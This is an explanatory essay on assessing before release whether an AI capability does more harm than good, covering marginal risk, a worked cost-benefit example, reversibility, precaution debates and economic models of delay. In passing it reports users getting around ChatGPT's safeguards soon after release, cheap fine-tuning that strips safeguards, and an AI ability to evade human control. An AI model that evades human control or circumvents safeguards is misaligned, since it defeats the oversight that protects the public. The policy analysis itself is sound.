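# Judging before deployment whether an AI capability will do more harm than good

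## What it means to call a capability net harmful

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as find flaws in software or edit photographs, regardless of how people use it. The companies that build AI systems choose which capabilities to offer the public, and governments sometimes restrict or ban them. Both often have to decide before deployment, that is, before the developer makes the system available to users outside its own tests. At that point, they want to know whether the capability will do more harm than good.

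A judgement that a capability is net harmful is ex ante if made before deployment and ex post if made after use has produced evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

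*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines an initial harm as roughly an event that would, by default, leave someone worse off or violate one of their rights. Because of the words "by default", an event still counts as an initial harm if its effects are later repaired. For example, a worker who loses a job to AI and then receives more in compensation than the job paid has still suffered an initial harm, although the final effect on the worker's finances is positive. Correspondingly, a benefit is whatever leaves someone better off.

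Net harm is the harm a capability causes minus the benefit it causes, both measured against a world in which nobody released it. For example, if a chatbot explains lock-picking to a burglar who would otherwise have watched a video about it, the chatbot adds little harm. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It leaves out benefits, so it is not enough to determine whether a capability is net harmful or worth having.

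### Possible harm and net harm

Almost any useful capability could do harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes a model that can attack computer systems as a hazard, which may or may not lead to harm, since defenders can use the same model to strengthen their systems. One plausible account of how someone could hurt others with a capability is enough to show that it could be used for harm. Showing that it will do more harm than good also requires knowing how many people will use it that way and how severe the harm will be, then comparing the total harm with the benefits to other users.

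Developers' safety rules mostly rely on the weaker claim. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use according to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, focuses most on capabilities with an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and often leave out conditions outside the model. Older safety-critical industries limit the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

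A company trying to prevent catastrophe has good reason to act on the mere possibility of one, so its list of dangerous capabilities can include some that are not net harmful.

Some capabilities are easy to call net harmful. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, say that society should prefer some capabilities not to exist, and give as an example DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in images. They also judge that models designed to strip watermarks from AI-generated images are likely to do more harm than good. Neither tool has much benefit, so nobody needs a good estimate of how often people misuse it. General-purpose capabilities rarely have so little benefit, which makes them harder to judge.

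### From capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into development, diffusion (the capability reaches users), use, initial harm and impact. In their running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate spear phishing, sending people personalised messages that trick them into giving up access or information. The initial harm occurs when a message works and the criminal gets into a company's systems. The impact comes later and may be far larger. In this case the company makes arms, and the criminal sells its documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

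Who gets access depends partly on the developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn customers away, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, because anyone can then run and alter a copy. Access can also spread further than the developer intended, as when Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

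The same capability can serve harmful or legitimate purposes, depending on who uses it. Anderljung and Hazell note that a question about the most effective ways to hack a network might come from an attacker or a security professional, and that a phishing message can read much like a marketing email. Testers can check whether a model writes convincing phishing messages, and they can attack its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers add to stop harmful use. Neither test can show how many people will use the model for phishing.

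Experiments can only partly show what the phishers could have done without AI. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants an AI system and others only an ordinary resource such as the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. This measures how much the system helps those participants on that task. It doesn't show whether a real criminal without the system would have hired a writer or given up.

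The severity of the harm depends even more on things outside the capability itself. A list of toxic molecules hurts nobody until someone makes and spreads them, so the harm depends on whether chemical suppliers screen their orders as well as on the software that produced the list. It also depends on how other people respond. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in blocking it. A forecast of email's harm based only on the number of spammers would have been far too high, and studying email software more closely would not have corrected it.

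A laboratory can test only part of what determines whether a capability is net harmful, and even that part is uncertain. OpenAI treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound, because techniques for drawing performance out of models keep improving. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a way to document how a capability leads, through technical and social steps, to effects on society. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Microsoft had developed a risk model for any of the risk areas it covers.

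### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. People use a capability 1,000,000 times, each use does 1 unit of good, and each misuse does 5,000 units of harm. A positive net result means the release did more good than harm.

| Case | Misuses | Harm added | Benefit added | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. One misuse in 10,000 uses | 100 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | +500,000 |
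| B. One misuse in 4,000 uses | 250 | 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 | -250,000 |
| C. As B, but 60% of the misuses would have happened anyway | 250 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | +500,000 |
| D. As C, but users could also have got 60% of the benefit elsewhere | 250 | 500,000 | 400,000 | -100,000 |
| E. As A, but one of the 100 misuses costs 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,495,000 | 1,000,000 | -495,000 |

The model is the same in every row, so any test of it would give the same score in each. A and B differ only in what users choose to do. The break-even point is one misuse in 5,000. An assessor who expects one in 10,000 will wrongly judge the capability net beneficial if the true rate is slightly more than double that, and must make the estimate before deployment.

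Row D corrects a mistake that is easy to make after row C, which is to discount only the harm. If existing tools offer misusers a substitute, they may offer one to everybody else as well, and the benefit needs the same discount. An equal discount on both sides shrinks the total without changing its sign. Existing alternatives can therefore make a net harmful capability net beneficial only when they serve misusers better than they serve other people. In row E, the sign depends on an event that occurs once in a million uses, which an average can hide.

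Anderljung and Hazell give the general form, which they call the Value Ratio:

$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the misuses do more harm than the uses do good. The ratio is 0.5 in row A and 1.25 in row B. It does not subtract what would have happened anyway, so rows C and D need that subtraction as a further step.

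The ratio alone also doesn't determine whether to restrict a capability. Anderljung and Hazell multiply it by a second quantity, targetedness, which compares how much a restriction cuts misuse with how much it cuts ordinary use. In row A, where the capability is worth having, a filter that stops 80% of misuses and 10% of ordinary uses prevents 400,000 units of harm and loses about 100,000 units of benefit, so the filter is worth having too. In row B, where the capability is net harmful, a filter that stops 10% of misuses and 20% of ordinary uses makes things worse. The sign of the net result is enough to decide only when the restriction is a complete and effective ban, which stops all misuse and all ordinary use.

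### Compared with what

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already pose. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence that the new models add to that risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

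In two of their own cases, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers and defenders had long used such tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but the new models could produce pictures of a specific person, required little skill, and in many cases ran on a phone.

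A finding of low marginal risk applies only to the time when it was made. The first verdict assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminal groups were using general-purpose AI. It remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

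There is also no agreed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release looks acceptable beside the last while the total risk climbs. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% overall. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope for open-weight models in particular. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the increase should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It also warns that companies that include their rivals' expected releases in the baseline may each behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

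OpenAI fixes part of its baseline in the past. Its threshold for biological and chemical capability is based on what a model adds to the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps the baseline from drifting, but it also counts against a new model harm that people could already do with last year's models. Today's world is the right comparison for a single company judging what its own release will change, while a regulator concerned with the whole industry needs the fixed date. OpenAI's framework allows for both, because the company can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's.

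### Three kinds of ignorance

An assessor may know exactly what the harm is but not how often it will happen. This was true of deepfake pornography and is true of phishing. It is the easiest kind of ignorance to deal with, because similar harms have happened before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI, using only sources outside the model (base rates, past cases and expert review), and then estimates how much risk language models add. The method has less evidence to use when there are few past cases. According to *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to update risk estimates as a system runs, building informative starting estimates for complex real-world systems "remains an open research problem".

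Unknown uses are even harder to assess, because nobody can estimate the rate of a use that nobody has thought of. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to submit 1,001 responses to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them a model had written them. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity penalty in MegaSyn, a program for finding new drugs, by swapping a 1 and a 0. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than known chemical weapons. Kapoor and colleagues say that their six steps do not cover risks of which people have no prior understanding. Unforeseen uses can also be good, so not knowing them is not by itself a reason for caution.

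The third gap is how everyone else will respond. Partly because of the Idaho episode, the US government's portal for public comments added tests to screen out automated submissions. Bernardi and colleagues point to pedestrian road collisions and smoking in Britain, both of which rose and then fell as society adjusted, helped by measures such as speed limits and safety campaigns. Responses can also make things worse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI outputs which are acceptable one at a time may add up to severe harm through repetition and feedback between users and systems, though it offers this as an illustrative scenario, not as evidence that every system develops this way. More research before release can narrow the estimate of a known harm, but it is much less useful for predicting responses, because the people involved have not yet decided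 what to do.

### Gainers, losers and reversibility

A net figure adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. In row A of the example, a million uses bring 1 unit each, and the victims of a hundred misuses lose 5,000 units each. The total is well above zero, but the victims may never have used the capability, as with a woman whose photograph someone else uploads. Adding gains and losses this way treats them as exchangeable, which someone who sees the harm as a violation of a right will not accept. Ziosi and colleagues make a related complaint that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to deep uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify. They also note that with general-purpose systems it can be unclear which impacts will fall on users and which on other people.

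The developer collects revenue from a capability's uses but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, bears only some of the potential harm. This gives the developer, which has the best information before release, a reason to interpret that information optimistically.

How much harm a mistaken judgment before release does depends on reversibility, the extent to which a developer or government can undo the release once harm appears. The provider of a closed model can quickly block access to it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because even if a hosting site takes it down, which hinders casual misusers, copies survive elsewhere. Blocking access also doesn't undo harm already done. Shutting off an image generator, for example, does not retrieve the images it made. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for harms that people would feel at once or could not feasibly remedy. Where a release is reversible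 and the early harms are small, a wrong guess does little damage and use will soon correct it. Where a release is irreversible, the decision is subject to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. It also raises the question of how long waiting is worthwhile, which economists have modeled formally.

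## Arguments about what can be known before use

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and are able to change it. While a technology is young, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so, and once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". He gave the example of the car, saying that in 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes the later difficulty to technologies' growing dependence on one another, because changing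 one then means changing many.

Collingridge thought that trying to improve forecasts was hopeless for a new technology. An assessor decides under risk when she can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. With a new technology, he argued, she decides under ignorance, because she can't complete the list. She can still calculate an expected net harm, but it will leave out whatever she failed to think of.

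Collingridge therefore worked on the other half of the dilemma and advised people to make decisions that they could easily correct. He called a decision "highly corrigible" if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake would do only a little damage that they could soon repair. Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs wherever nobody knew what a correction would cost. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and applied these tests to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also distrusted reliance on a few experts.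 In the 1930s, the findings of one leading authority on lead came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and that limit was wrong.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy objects that deciding how much to pay for it requires the foresight that Collingridge said people lack. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from petrol cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. A developer can't spend its whole budget on finding and correcting errors, so it needs some idea of how frequent and severe they will be. Croy argues that people who are completely ignorant of a technology's effects have no reason to prefer a path that makes errors easier to find and correct. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare. His example is the electric car, whose effects people could forecast far better in 1990 than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in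 1908.

Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This works fairly well for AI. A company that doesn't know how people will use its model still knows whether it can switch the model off, and knows that it can't recall published weights. Reversibility is therefore one of the few relevant facts an assessor can largely establish before release. Croy is right that this doesn't settle how much benefit to give up for reversibility, the question behind economists' formal case for delay.

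Deployment also becomes harder to reverse as a capability is used. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that companies continuously deploy AI in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a bad effect only after it has done significant harm. The company could still switch the model off then, but much of the burden would fall on hospitals that had built their work around it.

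### Dispersed knowledge

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that the dilemma identifies a problem of timing without explaining why the knowledge is missing. The economist Friedrich Hayek had offered one explanation in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), though he was writing about economic planning, not dangerous technology. He argued that the facts a central planner needs never exist in one place, because so much depends on "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Statistics can't convey this to a planning board, because compiling them means lumping together things whose differences may matter to the decision. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, with prices giving them the information they needed about everyone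 else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it even though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

Something similar is true of a new AI capability. A company's researchers can find out how well a model writes code, but only a particular accountant or fraudster knows, if anyone does, what they would do with it. Some of the knowledge does not exist yet. An article on the website of the Yale Journal on Regulation makes this point about American agencies, which invite public comments on proposed rules partly to learn what other people know. Even an agency that collected all of that knowledge would not know how the market would adapt. Likewise, a company that consults security firms or victims' groups before a release can learn what they already know, but they can't report on uses that nobody has invented.

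Some opponents of AI regulation conclude from this that governments cannot do it well. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that no level of American government can regulate AI effectively. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) uses Hayek's arguments against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who favours broad regulation. Acemoglu (2023) observes that people used Hayek's arguments for decades to reject all kinds of regulation, including rules on releasing new products. Sooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, quotes a historical version of the argument, in which a safety regulator looking at aeroplanes in 1910 could not have written the rulebook for the Boeing 737, because writing it took long experience.

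The aeroplane is a favourable example, though. Early crashes killed a few people at a time and left manufacturers free to change their designs, so learning from experience worked tolerably well. Hayek's argument also has limits. He allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best available scientific knowledge, which would include whether a molecule is poisonous, though not how many people want to poison somebody. Knowledge of harm is scattered, as knowledge of benefit is, but the market is much worse at collecting it. Prices can coordinate the use of tin because the people who want tin pay for it. A woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into an image generator takes no part in the sale, so the price doesn't reflect her loss.

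A company that releases a model to hundreds of millions of people at once could also be seen as a central planner, since it makes one decision on behalf of many strangers. If knowledge is too dispersed for a regulator to know that the capability is net harmful, the company can't know that it is net beneficial either.

### Precaution and permission

When neither side can know the answer, a lot depends on who has to prove their case. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is conclusive. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), all versions of the principle say that regulators should guard against potential harms "even if causal chains are unclear". The strong form forbids a technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm. A weaker form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments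 adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them.

The strong and weak forms lead to very different decisions. The strong form would have forbidden even the release in row A of the previous section's invented example, which did twice as much good as harm, because nobody could have proved that there would be no misuse. The weak form only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A regulator who accepts it still has to decide how likely and how serious a threat must be to justify action.

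Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defends the opposite default, that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that a particular one will bring serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise. His main objection to precaution is that it ignores the harm of forgone benefits. He takes this from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who in 1988 criticised the demand for "trial without error". If people must know how something new will turn out before they try it, they can't try anything new, and they remain exposed to dangers it would have reduced. A ban on software that finds security flaws, for example, leaves in place some flaws that defenders would have used it to find and fix.

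A decisive objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it undermines itself. A ban may also do harm, and nobody can prove that it won't, so a regulator who applied the principle to her own decisions could neither permit the software nor ban it. The weak form avoids this objection because it calls only for cost-effective measures, and a measure whose lost benefits outweigh the harm it prevents is not cost-effective.

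But the forgone benefits are also a forecast. Thierer complains that in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information in its $99 genetic test. Measuring the harm done by that order would require knowing how many customers would have acted on their results and how many would have been worse off for it. Those facts are as hard to get before use as the rate of misuse. Thierer also says that policymakers should not impose preventive restrictions without "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". No capability can have done actual harm before anyone has used it, so taken literally, this standard permits every new capability, much as strong precaution forbids every one.

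Thierer makes a more limited argument. He accepts precaution where the threatened harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and cites restrictions on uranium and bazookas as obvious examples. He also wants a cost-benefit analysis in each case. This brings him fairly close to the weak precautionary principle. Both require estimating how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether it could be undone. The main remaining disagreement is about which side loses when there is little evidence.

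Thierer's criteria fit some AI capabilities badly. Help with building a biological weapon could lead to catastrophic and irreversible harm, but that harm may be neither probable nor immediate. Fake sexual images of real people do largely psychological harm, which he puts among the kinds that generally don't justify precaution. Yet DeepNude was easy to judge net harmful because it had so little benefit. The criteria cover only harm, so they leave out this lack of benefit, which the cost-benefit analysis could include.

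The same ignorance can also lead to a much stricter policy than the weak principle. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, Janků argues that because dangerous capabilities may appear only after deployment, governments should decide which systems are too risky to build at all. He notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release despite earlier testing, and that further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. These cases are good evidence that tests miss things. But use exposed the ChatGPT failure while it was still small, roughly as Thierer would have predicted. Janků also has to assume that some later failure will be too severe to correct, and whoever lists the forbidden systems has to know in advance which systems would fail that badly.

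### Whether safety is a property of a model

To judge a capability before deployment, developers mostly study the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this can tell them only a limited amount. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it.

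They give three examples. A phishing email asks the recipient to open an attachment before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. With disinformation, even a model that never wrote a falsehood could summarise true stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

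The essay argues that a model often can't tell whether a single request is harmful, which limits what refusals can achieve. It also argues that studying the model can't show how much harm a whole capability will do. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, and it matters more for a decision about release.

The difficulty of judging harm before use affects how regulators should write restrictions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on global AI governance, reports that he is sceptical of banning AI techniques because they have both good and bad uses or don't correspond neatly to identifiable harms. Maas proposes focusing on capabilities instead. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that many capabilities present the same problem, since the capability to write a persuasive email is no easier to ban sensibly than a technique.

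They make an exception for sexual abuse material involving children, which a model should refuse to make because it is wrong whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed sexual images made without consent as well, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person in the picture agreed. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nudity, because legitimate users would lose little compared with what they would lose if models refused to write any emails. So a restriction can be worthwhile even when the context is unknown, if the harmless uses it blocks have little value.

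O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that intervening on the model is sometimes the best option and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. A stronger reply is that some capabilities are dangerous in nearly every context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast two traditions of safety assessment. Engineers have traditionally assessed a system in the setting where people will use it, so the safety case for a self-driving car covers particular road layouts and speed limits. People assessing the most advanced general-purpose models typically look for dangers that aren't tied to one application, such as the ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

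The reply is convincing for an ability to evade human control. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it, so learning more about the users would seldom change the verdict. The case of bomb-making instructions is a little less clear, since their harm depends on what a would-be bomber could already find in a library. A capability can be bad in nearly every context and still add very little harm. That may not matter for a complete ban, because when a capability has almost no benefit, even a small harm makes it net harmful. But software that finds security flaws, or a model that answers questions about biology, has many good uses, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the balance in these cases depends on facts outside the model.

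Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about single requests is weaker for systems that act on their own. They want red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully before release, to give early warning of models that can automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the evidence. A system that carried out all of those steps would have far more context than one that wrote a single email, although an attacker could still divide the work among several systems.

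### Lazar's defence of anticipating harm

If harm depends on context, the natural next step is to forecast the context too. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a limited version of this approach. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), he describes the aim as identifying an emerging technology's ethical problems early enough to change the technology.

The criticism Lazar takes most seriously is technological determinism, the belief that one can reliably predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties. This leaves out the institutions around the technology and the new uses people find for it. Lazar thinks many well-known warnings deserve this criticism, including much of the theory that superintelligent AI will end human life. He says the same of predictions that AI-written text would destroy democratic institutions and that online recommendations would inevitably trap people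 in bubbles of agreeable opinion. He also cites the fear that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets, when research found that its effects were modest at most.

He answers by limiting prediction to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. An analyst working within this horizon considers plausible extensions of existing systems and holds the surrounding institutions roughly fixed. If she lets both vary freely, there are too many possibilities to say anything useful. She also cannot influence a purely hypothetical system.

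Within the horizon, Lazar looks for discrete hazards and opportunities instead of making all-things-considered predictions. A hazard or opportunity is a feature of a system that makes some outcome more likely but not inevitable. His example is the AI agent, a system that carries out complex tasks without direct supervision. Large platform companies already hold considerable power over their users, so he expects agents released into that economy to concentrate power further. He presents this as one tendency among several and does not predict that platforms' agents will dominate. The method also addresses the complaint that such work feeds hype, since one can describe what a capability would do if it existed without claiming that anyone will build it.

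This is a good defence of looking for hazards, but it gives little support to a verdict of net harm. Lazar sets aside all-things-considered questions such as whether a capability does more harm than good. A list of hazards can give a developer reason to redesign an agent or add a safeguard. Justifying a ban also requires weighing the hazards against the opportunities, except in cases like DeepNude, where there are almost no opportunities to weigh.

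Lazar thinks acting early is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold: technical progress is fast, discoveries may soon be used across society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some way to influence those outcomes in advance. He regards the first and third as clearly true of AI. On the fourth, he points out that ethicists could help decide whether to permit human cloning but could do little to shape the process, whereas developers of AI agents can build in measures that affect how the agents behave.

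Lazar admits that the second condition is contentious, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technologies usually take a long time to become widely used products. He replies that much of the economy already runs on software from companies that build or finance AI, so a new model can reach billions of people through an update. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010 Facebook could put new research on predicting clicks in front of 700 million users within months. Both sides may be right, because access and adoption differ. A few criminals can do harm with access alone, so that harm can begin as soon as the update arrives. Job losses from AI depend on firms reorganising their work, which is slower and leaves more time to observe the effects.

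A wide range of possible outcomes is one of the conditions that make foresight valuable, because it raises the stakes, but it also makes any particular forecast more likely to be wrong. The difficulty is greatest for what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every sector of society. He suspects that it still falls within the horizon of foresight, provided that it resembles current systems and arrives in a world much like today's. He accepts that the method fails if either assumption is wrong.

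Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also published Lazar's, argues that good governance should work backwards from harms to their causes rather than forward from a hazard to its possible harms. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, planners who treated the broken levee as the hazard built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Working backwards is better at finding causes outside the technology, but it requires a harm that somebody can already describe. For a capability with no close precedent, reasoning forward from the hazard, as Lazar does, is often the only option.

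### Warnings that people heed

Lazar says it is hard to find a futurist who takes responsibility for past predictions. Even conscientious futurists would have trouble judging their own record, because a warning that leads people to prevent a harm looks false afterwards. His example is machine learning in decisions about people. Researchers warned that careless use would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities, and the harm so far has been smaller than a reader of their work might have feared. Lazar argues that the harm was smaller because researchers demonstrated the biases early, proposed ways to reduce them and campaigned against systems they could not fix, so it does not show that their warnings were exaggerated.

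This explanation is plausible, but the outcome doesn't prove it. The harm would also have seemed modest if the danger had never been great, if organisations had adopted the systems slowly, or if much of the discrimination had gone unnoticed. Anyone whose prediction of harm fails can also claim that people listened to the warning.

Scoring experts by the share of their warnings that are followed by harm can badly understate their accuracy. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 50 are true, and people act on 80% of them without being able to tell which are true. If acting on a true warning always prevents the harm, only the 10 true warnings that people ignored end in visible harm, so the experts appear to have been right 10% of the time instead of 50%. Counting only the 20 ignored warnings gives the correct figure, because 10 of those were true. But this method fails if people can partly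 tell which warnings are true. If they act on 90% of true warnings and 50% of false ones, they ignore 5 true warnings and 25 false ones, which gives a score of about 17%.

More detailed evidence can help. A scorer can check whether the predicted mechanism was real, whether anyone took measures that could have stopped it, and what happened where nobody did. The warning about machine learning does well on the first check, because researchers demonstrated biases in actual models. The warning about targeted advertising does badly on it, because researchers measured the advertising's effects and found them small. Thierer writes that most panics about technology "blow over in time", but a panic can blow over because the warning was wrong or because the warning led people to prevent the harm. Forecasters could also help by saying what they expect to happen if nobody responds, so that a later response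 would not count against them.

None of this works well for a complete ban. If a government bans a capability before anyone has used it and the ban holds everywhere, nobody observes the harm or the benefits it would have brought, so supporters and opponents can both go on believing they were right.

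## Economic models of when to wait and when to try

Waiting before a release is useful only if people learn something while they wait. Economists who model how long to wait reach opposite advice mainly because they assume different sources of learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes lab learning, where evidence of harm comes from time and study without wide use, from learning by doing, which happens only if people use the technology and is faster the more they use it. A delay means losing some of the technology's benefit in either case, but people learn about harms during the delay only if evidence can come from the lab.

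### Learning from time alone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume lab learning. Their imaginary economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Nobody knows at the start whether this will happen. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it is. As long as none occurs, the belief falls:

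$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

Each quiet year multiplies the odds of a disaster by the same fraction, $e^{-\lambda}$. If people start with a 20% belief, or odds of 1 to 4, and λ is 0.1 a year, ten quiet years multiply the odds by 0.37, to about 1 to 11, which is a belief of about 8%. Ten more lower it to about 3%. The equation doesn't include the number of sectors using the technology, so people would learn just as fast if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this for simplicity, and they argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

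They then ask what a planner would do, meaning an imagined decision-maker who counts everybody's gains and losses. Let $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ be the output of a sector under the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. After a disaster, each sector using the new technology suffers damage of $d_i$ times its output every year. With probability η it can't switch back. If damages are at least as large as output, the planner should switch sector $i$ to the new technology when

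$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(d_i-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, and the bracket is the value of the old technology's output lost from then on, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

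If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right side would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. So all the caution in this model comes from irreversibility. The planner gains what economists call the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This value doesn't depend on disliking risk, since Acemoglu and Lensman's planner waits despite being indifferent between a gamble and its average payoff.

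She also shouldn't wait equally long in every sector. The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first, and others should follow as μ, her estimated probability of disaster, falls. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up, because the expected damage is proportional to μ. Once the new technology is well ahead, halving μ makes adoption worthwhile in sectors where the excess damage is roughly twice as large.

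In their numerical example, the initial belief that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average and would trap half the sectors, with damages ranging from one to five times output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows at 2% a year, and the two technologies start out equally good. At first, the chance of a disaster that traps a given sector is 0.5% a year. Being trapped would do damage equivalent to 50 years' output even in the safest sector, so that sector should wait until the new technology is up to 25% better than the old one. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year.

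The example shows that moderate-looking assumptions can justify a very long wait, but the 40 years are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses, and they acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that matter.

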